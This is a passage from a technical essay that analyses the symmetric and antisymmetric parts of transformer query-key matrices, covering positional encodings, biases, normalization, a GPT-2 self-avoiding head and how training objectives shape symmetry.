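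The split of M therefore covers different things in different models. In GPT-2, position makes up a large part of the vectors that M multiplies. Song and Zhong measured the ratio of the position part's size to that of the token vectors, after subtracting their overall mean, and found 0.84 and 0.76 on two collections of text. In Llama 2, which uses RoPE, the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.21. In an ALiBi model, M can be symmetric even when the head attends much more to recent tokens.

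ALiBi also shows how the causal mask makes the symmetry of a score table arbitrary. The penalty m(i - j) is antisymmetric and m|i - j| is symmetric, but a decoder-only model behaves the same with either because they differ only where j > i, and the mask removes those entries.

### How rotary heads attend to a fixed distance

In the previous-token head built on a circle, A decided which token got the attention. Rotary models can do the same job without A.

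Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that attend to the token a fixed distance back. They used 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens and counted a head if it gave that token at least a tenth of its attention on average. All three models have such heads for distances below five. When the prompts consisted of random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their average attention at that distance, so the pattern hardly depends on the meaning of the text.

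The explanation is that, before the rotation, these heads give almost every token the same query or the same key, and often both. In each model, a single direction accounted for more than 90 percent of the squared size of the queries or of the keys, averaged over these heads. If both are constant, content drops out and the score is a sum of waves,

Σ A_l cos(θ_l d + φ_l),

with one wave for each rotary pair. The fast and medium waves add up at one distance and partly cancel at others. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) uses the same breakdown by frequency to explain other recurring attention patterns.

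Let μ be the average token vector. If every query is close to W_Q^T μ and every key is close to W_K^T μ, the score at distance d is about μ^T M_d μ. This compares a vector with itself, so A_d contributes nothing. The head's preference for the previous token therefore comes entirely from differences among the symmetric parts S_0, S_1, S_2 and so on, contrary to the popular reading that A encodes order. Because S_d varies with d, it can distinguish the previous token from the next one here, although a single symmetric M that responds only to relative position cannot.

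Cheng and colleagues attribute the constant queries and keys in the first layer of Gemma and Llama to the token vectors, which all form a similar angle with a shared axis. For Qwen, they attribute them to large bias terms, though they also describe these biases as much smaller than the vectors W_Q^T x and W_K^T y. If the biases do dominate, the score is roughly b_Q^T R^d b_K, where b_Q and b_K are the query and key biases, so the pattern would be in neither S_d nor A_d.

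In principle, a single rotary pair is enough for a head to attend a fixed number of steps back. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) constructs a head with constant queries and keys and the score β cos(d - i), which is highest when the distance d equals the chosen distance i. But 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so a token 44 places from the target scores almost as high as the target. By the paper's bound, a β of about 950 is enough to guarantee the target 99 percent of the attention in a context of 43 tokens, but a context of 44 tokens requires about 54,000. Jerad and colleagues prove more generally that, at any given numerical precision, a rotary head can look back a fixed number of steps only in texts up to some maximum length. Trained heads partly avoid the problem by combining several frequencies.

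### Biases

GPT-2 and many other models add a trained bias to each query and key. Without RoPE, the score becomes

x^T M y + x^T W_Q b_K + b_Q^T W_K^T y + b_Q^T b_K.

For a given query, both terms with b_K are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. The query bias does affect attention through the term b_Q^T W_K^T y, which raises or lowers each key's score by an amount that depends on the key but not the query.

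*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) confirmed this on RoBERTa-large, an encoder-only model. Replacing all key biases with random numbers between -5 and 5 left the model's accuracy on a sentiment test at 96.4 percent. Doing the same to the query biases reduced it to 70.1 percent.

With RoPE, the key bias rotates along with the key, so its contribution depends on distance and no longer cancels. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives the resulting term for a head that compares two objects at different positions. This term stays the same when the objects swap places, so it favors a position regardless of which object is there.

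Since M contains neither bias, S and A leave out the query bias, even when it strongly affects where a head attends. We could try to fix this by moving the bias into M. If all token vectors have a component of 1 along some unit vector e, then adding the matrix ev^T to M, with v = W_K b_Q, has the same effect as the query bias. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, leave biases out of their formulas because the softmax cancels them or a constant direction in the token vectors can reproduce them. O'Desky similarly uses an extra constant coordinate to turn a head with learned positions into a purely bilinear one. But the constant coordinate creates a more serious problem for the split.

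### Three matrices with identical attention

Let a be a unit vector perpendicular to e that stands for some feature, such as being punctuation. Consider three heads without RoPE:

| Matrix | Score of query x with key y | Symmetric share |
|---|---|---|
| ae^T - ea^T | a · x - a · y | 0 |
| -ea^T | -a · y | 1/2 |
| -ea^T - ae^T | -a · x - a · y | 1 |

The scores differ only by multiples of a · x, which is the same for all of a query's keys. So the three heads produce the same attention map for every text, with or without a causal mask. For example, if a text has two tokens, with feature values 0 and 2, both queries give them weights of 0.88 and 0.12 in all three heads when there is no mask. Yet one matrix is purely antisymmetric, one is purely symmetric, and one is split equally between the two parts. More generally, the symmetric share of -ea^T + c ae^T is 1/2 - c/(1 + c^2), which takes every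 value from 0 to 1 as c varies.

Heads that behave the same way can therefore have different symmetric shares and respond differently to ablation. Deleting A from ae^T - ea^T leaves uniform attention, so A looks essential. Deleting it from -ea^T - ae^T changes nothing. Deleting it from -ea^T halves the scores, and the weights in the example become 0.73 and 0.27. A researcher who ran this experiment on the three heads would report three different roles for A, although all three heads avoid punctuation.

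The training data doesn't determine which version a model ends up with, because the loss is the same for all of them. In small language models trained on Shakespeare, Morrow found that the gradient of the key bias was numerically zero throughout training, whatever the optimizer. The ae^T term is like the key bias in this respect, because both only add a number that depends on the query. Their size depends on initialization and on details of the optimizer. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, would favor -ea^T and a share of one half.

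Real token vectors do have constant components. The normalization layers in GPT-2 add the same trained offset to every token vector before it reaches the head. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) argues that in rotary models, a few extremely large activations act as bias vectors after normalization and help the head put its attention on a token where it does no harm. Rotation changes the contribution of such a bias with distance, so the bias can work across a long context only if it lies mostly in slowly rotating pairs.

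RoPE also removes much of the freedom behind the three matrices. The term x^T M_d e depends on d, so it no longer adds the same number to all of a query's scores. Only unrotated pairs of dimensions keep the full freedom, though slowly rotating pairs come close.

### Normalization and directions that tokens never use

Most transformers normalize each token vector before a head reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor called the gain. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the average of the coordinates, and often adds an offset at the end.

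Folding the gain into M does not mix its symmetric and antisymmetric parts. The query and the key read the same normalized vector, so if D is the diagonal matrix of gains, the new matrix is DMD, with symmetric part DSD and antisymmetric part DAD. But folding changes the norms and can change the symmetric share, as stretching one coordinate of the toy head did.

The division by length can't be part of M because it differs from token to token. It multiplies the contributions of S and A to the score for a given pair of tokens by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ratio. But it does affect the separation of content from position, because when the content part of a token vector grows, the division shrinks the position part. Menary and colleagues show that a head can read one part without interference from the others only if each part has a constant length and all parts are perpendicular.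 In models they trained to add numbers, changing the lengths by up to 10 percent made attention jump to a different token about 1 percent of the time.

They also study models that normalize queries and keys after computing them. In these models, splitting M no longer separates the scores into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, and even a symmetric M can produce asymmetric scores. For example, if W_Q = diag(2, 1) and W_K = diag(1/2, 1), then M is the identity matrix, so S = M and A = 0. But for the tokens x = (1, 1) and y = (1, 0), the dot product of x's normalized query with y's normalized key is 0.89, while the dot product of y's normalized query with x's normalized key is 0.45.

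LayerNorm also removes each token vector's component along the direction (1, 1, ..., 1) by subtracting the average of its entries, though the gain and offset can put some of it back. The part of M that acts on directions tokens never occupy has no effect on attention, but it still counts towards the norms of S and A. For example, suppose we give the toy head a third coordinate that is zero for every token, and set the entries of M that link it to the first coordinate to 5 and -5. Every score stays the same, but the symmetric share falls from 0.83 to 0.16.

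A single unused direction among hundreds rarely matters this much. But token vectors may also vary little in many other directions, and the unweighted norm counts those as much as the directions that distinguish tokens.

### Possible remedies

One remedy for the three matrices is centring. Subtracting the average token vector μ from every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so it is always allowed. Subtracting it from the query as well leaves a term that has to be kept separately:

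(x - μ)^T M (y - μ) + μ^T M (y - μ).

The first term compares two tokens by how they differ from the average, and the second is a preference for certain keys that is the same for every query. In the three punctuation heads, the comparison term is zero, and all three have the same preference for certain keys. This matches how the heads behave, and it leaves nothing to explain with S and A.

The shared preference matters in trained models. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) adds a trained score for each token that raises or lowers its attention from every query. During training, this score approaches the average of the query-key scores in the token's column, with a closer match in deeper layers. Apart from a constant, that average is the shared preference μ^T M (y - μ). An analysis that reports only the split of the centred matrix would miss this preference.

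Another option is a fixed convention, such as always folding in the gain and choosing the matrix with the smallest norm among those that give the same attention. That would select -ea^T from the three. A convention makes heads comparable, but the share of one half would still come from it rather than from the head's behavior.

A better measure would weight M by real activations. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction, and let Σ^(1/2) be its symmetric square root. Then

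||Σ^(1/2) S Σ^(1/2)||^2 / ||Σ^(1/2) M Σ^(1/2)||^2

is the fraction of the average squared comparison score that comes from S, when one draws the query and the key independently. Unused directions drop out, and so does the choice of units. If the two coordinates of the toy head's tokens vary equally and independently in the original units, the stretched version and the version with an unused coordinate both return to 0.83.

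The share now depends on the texts used to estimate Σ, not only on the weights. Tokens in a real text are also not independent draws. For a rotary model, one would also have to compute the share separately at each distance, or weight the distances by how often the head attends across them.

### Cross-attention

None of these remedies helps when queries and keys come from different spaces. In a translation model, output tokens attend to input tokens, and in many image generators, parts of the image attend to words in the prompt. Menary and colleagues write the general query-key matrix M with N_x rows and N_y columns, where N_x and N_y are the dimensions of the two spaces. If these dimensions differ, M + M^T is undefined.

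If the query and key spaces in cross-attention have the same dimension, we can compute S and A, but they have no clear meaning. The expression y^T M x would treat a word vector as an image vector and vice versa, which the model never does. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In self-attention, rotating the token space acts on both sides of M and preserves the symmetric share. In cross-attention, we can rotate the key space without rotating the query space, and the model's output stays the same if we adjust everything that reads from or writes to the key space. If the toy head's matrix came from cross-attention, rotating the key space by 45 degrees would make it perfectly symmetric, and other angles would give any symmetric share between 0.67 and 1.

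## A GPT-2 head that attends to related words but not to the same word

GPT-2 is convenient for trying the split on a trained head because it uses the same query-key matrix M at every distance between tokens. Migliarini's *The Self-Hating Attention Head* applies the split to head 5 of layer 1 in GPT-2 small (both numbered from zero). When the query is "cat," the head attends to "dog" and "horse" but not to "cat," whether at the query's own position or at an earlier copy of the word. Migliarini attributes this to negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part S. The study was a final project for a course run by ARENA, an AI safety training program.

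### What the head attends to

After looking at hundreds of sequences, Migliarini summarized the head's behavior in three rules. A token attends to other tokens of the same category, such as colors, animals or days of the week. It doesn't attend to itself or to copies of itself. If the text contains no other member of its category, it attends to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

To measure this, Migliarini shuffled words from hand-picked categories into a list ("blue sad cat purple purple 24" and so on) and marked which keys the rules predict for each query. The head's score is the average of -log P over all query tokens, where P is the total attention a token gives to its predicted keys. A perfect head would score 0, and a token that gives half its attention to the predicted keys contributes 0.69. This head's score was uniquely low among the model's heads. HeadVis, a tool described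 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, supports the same kind of search by plotting heads against various metrics, since heads at the extremes often do something interpretable. But Migliarini's metric can't separate category matching from self-avoidance, because attention to the wrong category and attention to the same word both reduce P.

Migliarini then replaced each earlier component's output with its average and checked whether the score got worse. Replacing the token embeddings or the output of the first MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) made the score worse, while replacing the position vectors or the first attention layer's output made almost no difference. The head's input at each position therefore depends almost entirely on the token there, so Migliarini approximates it by the token's embedding plus the first MLP's output for that embedding.

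With one fixed vector per token, we can compute the score of any pair in the vocabulary from the weights alone. The ten highest-scoring keys for "red" are all variants of "green," "blue," "yellow" and "white," and neither "red" nor "RED" is among them. Migliarini also applied the Leiden algorithm, which looks for densely connected groups in a network, to the scores between 3,000 common English tokens. The resulting clusters grouped tokens with related meanings. They support only the first rule, because a token's cluster depends on its scores with other tokens, not with itself.

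The evidence for self-avoidance is the low scores on the table's diagonal, which shows each token's score with itself, and examples such as "east," which doesn't attend to "East," "Eastern" or "eastern." The head needs no separate mechanism to avoid these variants if their vectors are nearly the same, because a key close to x must get a score close to x^T M x. Migliarini also plotted the average score of a pair against the cosine similarity of its two vectors. The average peaks at a similarity of about 0.95 rather than 1. Most pairs have a similarity between 0.6 and 0.9, so relatively few pairs determine where the peak is.

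### The argument from negative eigenvalues

Let x be the vector of a token, y that of a related word and z that of an unrelated one. Migliarini's condition for the head is

x^T M y > x^T M x > x^T M z.

The middle term equals x^T S x because A contributes nothing to a token's score with itself. Whatever keeps that score low must therefore be in S.

Migliarini next computed the scores from S and A separately. S alone reproduced the pattern of high scores within categories and low scores on the diagonal, while A had a negligible effect. Migliarini gives no numbers for this comparison, such as the category score of each part, which would have shown how much of the behavior remains without the other part. Migliarini does report that the largest singular value is 1.86 for S and 1.35 for A, and that the scores from A are much smaller overall.

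A ratio of 0.72 between the largest singular values isn't negligible. If the other singular values had the same ratio, the head's symmetric share would be about 0.66. The scores from A may still be small because the token vectors point in similar directions.

Only negative eigenvalues of S can reduce a token's score with itself. Migliarini therefore proposes that a token suppresses attention to itself by having a large component along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, and cites the fact that 33 of the 64 eigenvalues of S are negative as a structural basis.

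To test this, Migliarini multiplied the negative eigenvalues by a factor α, rebuilt S and recomputed the scores for α = 1.1, 0 and -0.5. In the resulting heat maps, the diagonal became brighter as α fell, while related words kept their high scores. Migliarini doesn't give numbers for this result either.

### Why the count explains nothing

O'Desky shows that S has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues in this head, so its rank is 128, twice that of M. The 33 negative eigenvalues are those among the 64 eigenvalues largest in absolute value. If the steering experiment used only those 64, it left out the other 31 negative eigenvalues, which are smaller in absolute value.

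The even division holds for any head whose 64 query directions and 64 key directions are all linearly independent, and O'Desky found it in every head of GPT-2 small. That includes the first-layer head that, according to Kamoda and colleagues, gives its highest scores to pairs of identical tokens. The count is the same whether a head attends to copies of a word or does not, so it can't cause the difference. Even among the 64 largest eigenvalues, 33 is only one more than half.

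The sizes of the eigenvalues are a better candidate, because the head's construction doesn't fix them. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) interprets the size of negative eigenvalues as the strength of suppression in a one-layer model with two heads. The model sees two names, then one of them again, and has to output the name that occurred only once. The first head's query-key matrix has an eigenvalue of about -5.2, which Adhikari calls moderate suppression, and the second head's has one of about -17.5, which Adhikari calls strong. These are eigenvalues of the whole matrix between token embeddings, not of its symmetric part, but a real negative eigenvalue of either guarantees a direction in which a vector has a negative score with itself. However, only the last token's attention affects the answer in a one-layer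 model, and the last token in this task is a marker, not a name, so a name's score with itself plays no role in solving the task.

Size has to be combined with information about the token vectors. O'Desky proposes several measures that compare the positive and negative eigenvalues, but cautions that these measures alone do not identify what a head computes.

### What self-avoidance requires

A negative eigenvalue that lowers the score of "cat" with itself may lower its score with "dog" just as much, in which case it doesn't affect which of the two gets more attention. The large component along a negative direction that Migliarini proposes is therefore not enough to explain why the head attends to related words but not to the same word.

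We can work out what is needed by assuming that the avoidance is mutual, so that "cat" gives "dog" a higher score than "cat" and "dog" gives "cat" a higher score than "dog":

x^T M y > x^T M x and y^T M x > y^T M y.

When we add the two inequalities, the contributions of A cancel, which leaves 2 x^T S y > x^T S x + y^T S y. Moving everything to one side gives

(x - y)^T S (x - y) < 0.

The same steps for an unrelated word z, with the inequalities reversed, give (x - z)^T S (x - z) > 0. So S must be negative along differences between words of the same category and positive along differences between words of different categories. A negative direction that related words share doesn't help, because it cancels when one word is subtracted from the other.

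A head with three coordinates can do this. The first coordinate stands for being an animal, the second for being a color, and the third separates the words within a category. Let M be diagonal with entries 1, 1 and -1, so that S = M and A = 0, and let

cat = (2, 0, 1), dog = (2, 0, -1), red = (0, 2, 1).

With "cat" as the query, "dog" scores 5, "cat" scores 3 and "red" scores -1, which become weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. "Cat" has a positive score with itself, so self-avoidance doesn't require a negative self-score. If the third coordinate were 1 for every token, the negative eigenvalue would subtract 1 from every score, which would leave the softmax weights unchanged.

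This also rules out heads with W_Q = W_K. For them, (x - y)^T S (x - y) is never negative, so two tokens can never both attend more strongly to each other than to themselves. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) calls this kind of restriction a "sign wall." A trained head with separate query and key weights can overcome this restriction, but having negative eigenvalues doesn't mean that it does.

The condition on x - y also avoids some of the problems with S and A described above. Combining the two inequalities cancels any query bias, along with anything that adds a constant to all of a query's scores. The quantity in this condition is exactly zero for all three punctuation heads, even though their symmetric shares differ, so this use of S describes something the head does.

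But the condition only applies if the avoidance is mutual. If M is the identity matrix, x = (1, 0) and y = (2, 0), then x scores 1 with itself and 2 with y. M has no negative eigenvalues, and x scores higher with y only because y is longer. The list for "red" is therefore weak evidence without the list for "green." Migliarini's score table has high values throughout each category and low values on the diagonal, which suggests that the avoidance is often mutual.

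### What the steering experiment adds

Part of the steering result was guaranteed, because reducing α can never lower a token's score with itself, in this head or any other. That score is a positive part minus α times a second part, and neither part can be less than zero. When α is 0 or below, S has no negative eigenvalues, so scores computed from S cannot show mutual self-avoidance for any pair of words. In the three-coordinate head, "cat" scores 4 with both itself and "dog" at α = 0, and 4.5 with itself and 3.5 with "dog" at α = -0.5.

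Related words kept their high scores, which is more informative because algebra doesn't guarantee it. If this result holds up numerically, the head's category matching comes mostly from the positive eigenvalues, and the negative ones separate a word from related words. This would fit the three-coordinate picture well.

The recomputed scores come from the rebuilt S alone, so they leave out A. It cannot affect the diagonal, but it does affect the comparison with other words:

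x^T M y - x^T M x = x^T S y - x^T S x + x^T A y.

If A helps "cat" prefer "dog" to itself, it makes it harder for "dog" to prefer "cat" by the same amount.

Migliarini suggests that A might encode ordering. In this head, A probably doesn't encode word order, since removing the position vectors hardly changed the head's behavior. But it could distinguish the earlier word from the later one in a sequence such as the days of the week. Migliarini quotes an earlier description of this head as showing "Succession or pairs related behavior," and succession has a direction. The category score can't detect this, because it counts "Monday" attending to "Tuesday" and "Tuesday" attending to "Monday" as equally correct. Comparing the scores for the two directions across the vocabulary would show whether A does anything systematic.

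The eigenvalue argument also doesn't explain the third rule. Migliarini's inequality implies that a token scores higher with itself than with unrelated words. A color word in a text with no other color words should then attend to itself, unless the first token scores even higher. The query bias could give the first token that higher score, but the formula used for the vocabulary table omits biases.

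### Completing the explanation

The first step would be to compute (x - y)^T S (x - y) for many pairs of related and unrelated words. In terms of the eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors p_i of S, it is

Σ λ_i (p_i · (x - y))^2,

so it would show which negative eigenvalues matter and whether a few of them are responsible for most of the effect. One can check the total against the running model. In a text where "cat" comes after "dog," take the logarithm of the weight that "cat" gives "dog" divided by the weight it gives itself. Do the same for "dog" in a text with the words in the opposite order. If position really is irrelevant to this head, the two logarithms add up to -(x - y)^T S (x - y)/8, where 8 is the square root of the head dimension.

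The second step is to intervene in GPT-2, using ordinary text as well as word lists. The intervention would remove the negative eigenvectors that separate related words and leave A and the biases in place. One would then measure attention to the same word, its variants and the rest of its category. As a control, one would remove negative eigenvectors of similar size along which related words hardly differ. If the explanation is right, the first change should make "cat" attend to "cat" but still not to "red," and the control should not make "cat" attend to "cat." Removing A separately and taking the same measurements would quantify its effect, so far described only as "negligible." It would also help to measure the effect on GPT-2's next-word predictions, because the existing evidence doesn't show how the model benefits from a head that attends to related words but not to the same word.

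## How the training objective shapes symmetry in encoders and decoders

To find out how common symmetry is and where it comes from, we need to look at more than one GPT-2 head. Saponati and colleagues measured it in dozens of models and related it to the training objective. Encoder-only models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, while decoder-only models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. According to the paper, two-sided prediction makes M more symmetric, and next-token prediction concentrates M's norm in a few columns. The measurements mostly support both claims, but the proofs have gaps.

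### Training adds outer products of token vectors

The score of query token i with key token j is x_i^T M x_j. Its derivative with respect to M is the outer product x_i x_j^T, so gradient descent changes M by a weighted sum of such products:

ΔM ∝ G, where G = Σ β_ij x_i x_j^T.

The sum runs over all pairs in which query i may attend to key j, and β_ij measures how much a higher score for that pair would reduce the loss. Each term raises the scores of queries similar to x_i with keys similar to x_j, so it acts as a small one-way lookup like the verb-subject head.

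To simplify, the derivation drops the softmax and ignores how a token's attention can affect predictions at other positions through later layers. It also treats x_i as the vector of the token the model is predicting, which a real model doesn't receive as input. In GPT-2 the query comes from the token before it, and BERT usually puts a mask symbol in its place.

Moreover, models train W_Q and W_K rather than M. A small training step changes M by an amount proportional to

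W_Q W_Q^T G + G W_K W_K^T.

Saponati and colleagues treat the update as proportional to G. This is true on average for random initial weights, but not necessarily later in training. Once W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T differ, even a symmetric G can produce an asymmetric update.

### Why two-sided prediction favors symmetry

If tokens i and j each help predict the other, the pair contributes

β_ij x_i x_j^T + β_ji x_j x_i^T,

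which is symmetric when the two weights are equal. The theorem assumes that they have the same sign and roughly the same size. In other words, if attending to j helps to predict i, then attending to i should help about as much to predict j. This is often only roughly true. "Einstein" makes "Albert" almost certain as the preceding word, while "Albert" leaves many surnames open. But rough equality is enough. If the two token vectors are perpendicular, the pair's symmetric share is

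(β_ij + β_ji)^2 / (2(β_ij^2 + β_ji^2)),

which is still 0.9 when one weight is twice the other.

A bigger problem is that BERT predicts only the masked tokens, usually 15 percent of the text. In the derivation, only these tokens act as queries, so a term has a counterpart in the same text only if its key is also masked, which is true of about 15 percent of terms. (The paper gives roughly 25 percent, based on comparing paired with unpaired terms at masking rates between 15 and 30 percent.) With equal weights and perpendicular token vectors, the symmetry score would be 0.15 on the scale from -1 to 1, but the paper reports 0.51 for BERT-base. The remaining symmetry must have another source, such as overlapping token vectors or pairs that balance out over many texts.

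In a decoder, only the later token of a pair can attend to the other, so the pair contributes a single outer product. The symmetric share of that product is (1 + t^2)/2, where t is the cosine of the angle between the two tokens' vectors. Next-token prediction should therefore produce matrices with symmetric shares of one half or slightly more, rather than antisymmetric matrices.

### Large columns in decoders

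For decoders, the second theorem predicts a different asymmetry, which the paper calls column dominance. Column k of M multiplies coordinate k of the key token, so that coordinate strongly influences the scores when the column has a large norm. The theorem states that, above some threshold, more columns than rows have large norms.

The proof starts with a token y that serves as the key for many queries x_i. Together these pairs contribute (Σ β_i x_i) y^T to the update. The paper assumes that token vectors are independent with mean zero, that the queries vary more along some coordinates than others, and that y varies equally along all of them. Every column of the update then has the same expected squared norm, and rows for coordinates with below-average variance have a smaller expected squared norm than the columns do. When y is the query instead, these results for rows and columns are swapped.

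The next step compares how often a token can be a key and how often it can be a query. At position k in a text of N tokens, it is a possible key for the N - k later tokens and a possible query for the k - 1 earlier ones. The theorem assumes that, for most tokens in the vocabulary, N - k is larger than k - 1 on average. If a token is equally likely to appear anywhere in the text, the two averages are equal and the argument predicts no column dominance.

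But columns can't be larger than rows on average. The squared row norms and the squared column norms both add up to ||M||^2, and there are equally many of each. Only the spread can differ, and in the first step the rows are uneven, since those with above-average variance are larger than the columns. According to the proof, row norms end up with the larger variance, and the next step applies a lemma that more variance means more extreme values. This would give large rows, not large columns. The lemma also isn't true in general. For example, a coin flip between -1 and 1 has a larger variance than a normal variable with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only the normal variable ever exceeds 1.

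Column dominance in trained decoders therefore needs another explanation, and one candidate is the first token of the text. In many decoders, this token attracts a lot of attention and its vector has a few extremely large coordinates. Every later token can use it as a key, but as a query it can attend only to itself, always with weight 1, so its query has no effect on the loss. Outer products with this vector on the key side would enlarge a few columns, but nothing would enlarge the corresponding rows.

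Training a model on reversed text could separate the two explanations. Reversal swaps N - k and k - 1, so the paper's counting argument would predict dominant rows, while the first-token explanation would still predict dominant columns. Such models are practical to train. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that next-token prediction has no built-in direction and cites earlier work in which training on reversed text worked about as well as training on text in its normal order.

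### The two scores

Without the extra factor of 2 in its printed definition, the symmetry score equals 2 × (symmetric share) - 1. The paper's appendix keeps this factor and reaches the stated range of -1 to 1 only by assuming that tr(M^2) is at most half of ||M||^2. The identity matrix violates this assumption, because its tr(M^2) and ||M||^2 both equal N. The conversions below assume that the published scores omit the extra factor. If the scores include it, the actual symmetric shares are half as far from one half as the converted values.

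The directionality score compares unusually large rows with unusually large columns:

d = (r - c)/(r + c).

Here r is the sum of the row norms that are more than γ standard deviations above the average row norm, and c is the same sum for columns. The score is -1 when only columns have norms this far above average, and 1 when only rows do.

Despite its name, this directionality score doesn't measure the antisymmetric part, and it has nothing to do with word order. In an antisymmetric matrix, row k is minus column k, so their norms are equal and d is 0, just as for a symmetric matrix. The score also depends on the choice of coordinates. For the lookup M = uv^T with perpendicular u and v, rotating the token space so that u and v change places turns M into its transpose. This flips the sign of d but leaves the symmetric share unchanged.

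### Scores of trained models

Saponati and colleagues computed both scores for every layer and reported the median over the layers of each model. A selection:

| Model | Type | Symmetry score | Symmetric share | Directionality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 0.77 | 0.89 | -0.79 |
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | 0.76 | -0.08 |
| BERT-large | encoder | 0.44 | 0.72 | -0.03 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | 0.59 | -0.04 |
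| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | 0.58 | -0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | decoder | 0.17 | 0.59 | -0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | decoder | 0.00 | 0.50 | -0.65 or 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | decoder | 0.00 | 0.50 | -0.58 |

Encoders are generally more symmetric than decoders. BEiT, an image encoder that learns to fill in masked patches, has symmetry scores between 0.26 and 0.40. The paper reports the same contrast between encoders and decoders for other vision and audio models. In encoder-decoder models such as the T5 family, the encoder is more symmetric than the decoder, but the two don't differ clearly in directionality.

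The training objective alone doesn't determine the symmetry score. ModernBERT-base is an encoder, but its score of 0.18 is in the same range as GPT-2's and Llama 2 13B's. It differs from BERT in several ways, including its use of RoPE. Directionality scores overlap even more between encoders and decoders. BERT-tiny, an encoder, has the strongest column dominance in the published table. The table also lists Llama 3 8B twice, with directionality scores of -0.65 and 0.01.

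The scores near zero may be due to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key weights, rather than to the training objective. Every language model in the table with a symmetry score of 0.03 or less uses it, including Llama 3, Mistral and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The smaller Llama 2 models, which don't share key weights, score 0.12 and 0.17. Sharing may reduce symmetry because one set of key weights can't match several different sets of query weights. But the paper defines M only for equal numbers of query and key heads, so computing it for these models requires repeating the shared weights, and pairing them with the wrong query heads would also push the score towards zero.

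### Symmetry during training

The best evidence that the objective affects symmetry comes from a controlled comparison by Saponati and colleagues, who trained the same 12-layer BERT architecture from scratch, once to fill in masked tokens and once to predict the next token. Both scores start near zero. On all three datasets, the encoder became more symmetric than the decoder, and the decoder developed stronger column dominance. Architecture can't explain these differences, but the two versions differ in their attention mask as well as their objective.

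The late layers of the encoder became more symmetric than the early ones and settled sooner. In the decoder, some middle layers became strongly antisymmetric. The theory doesn't predict this, because the symmetry score of a single outer product is t^2, which is never negative.

The paper then tested whether encoders learn better if they start symmetric, by setting W_K = W_Q at initialization and training both freely afterwards. It measured speed-up as the fraction of training epochs saved in reaching the randomly initialized model's final loss.

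| Encoder | Dataset | Final loss, random start | Final loss, symmetric start | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers | Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The symmetric start helped in five of six cases, but it helped much less in the larger, 12-layer model, which ended slightly worse on Jigsaw, the smallest dataset. It is also unclear whether symmetry caused the improvement. If W_K = W_Q, M has no negative eigenvalues, so every head starts out matching similar tokens. Setting W_K = W_Q D, where D is a diagonal matrix with equally many entries of 1 and -1, would make M symmetric without this bias. If that start worked just as well, the benefit would come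 from symmetry itself.

The experiment also tests the symmetry theorem. Leaving biases aside, if G were exactly symmetric, W_Q and W_K would receive identical gradients and stay equal. The query-key matrices instead lost symmetry during training, although they remained more symmetric than those initialized randomly. Encoder updates are therefore only partly symmetric, and training introduces an antisymmetric part even when there was none at the start.

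### Models that keep query and key weights equal

If the antisymmetric part A is useful, a model without it should perform worse. *Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models* (Courtois, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) tests this by training BERT-base with W_Q = W_K throughout, which forces A to be zero. The tied model's loss began to drop sharply after 13,500 steps, compared with 25,000 for the standard model, but ended about 0.1 higher. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the tied model averaged 74.82 and the standard model 78.74. The largest drop, from 44.35 to 35.22, was on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

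Courtois and colleagues also trained a version with M = B U B^T, where queries and keys share the matrix B but each head has a free n-by-n matrix U. It scored 79.36, which is about as good as standard BERT given the variation between fine-tuning runs. They conclude that symmetry is undesirable and that attention needs to model asymmetric relationships. But a free U restores both the antisymmetric part and the negative eigenvalues of S. A third version with a symmetric U, free to have eigenvalues of either sign, would show which of the two the tied model needed.

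The same ambiguity affects *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026), in which Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis tied queries and keys in small models. The tied models did at least as well as standard ones at image classification. On CIFAR-100, for example, their accuracy was 44.7 percent, against 43.0 percent for the standard model. They did worse at manipulating lists of digits, where accuracy fell from 0.529 to 0.475 for reversing, from 0.753 to 0.691 for sorting, and from 0.524 to 0.471 for swapping the two halves.

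However, reversing and swapping don't require an antisymmetric part. To reverse a list, the first and last positions must take each other's digits, so the ideal attention map is symmetric, as it is for swapping halves. A head with W_Q = W_K still can't produce this map, because two tokens can never both score higher with each other than with themselves. Such a head could therefore fail at these two tasks because it lacks negative eigenvalues rather than because it lacks A.

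When Kayyam and colleagues added position terms that need not be symmetric, accuracy recovered to 0.770 for sorting and 0.530 for swapping. These terms can introduce asymmetry, but they can also lower each position's score with itself. But rescaling the large self-scores directly produced no consistent improvement, which is some evidence against the eigenvalue explanation.

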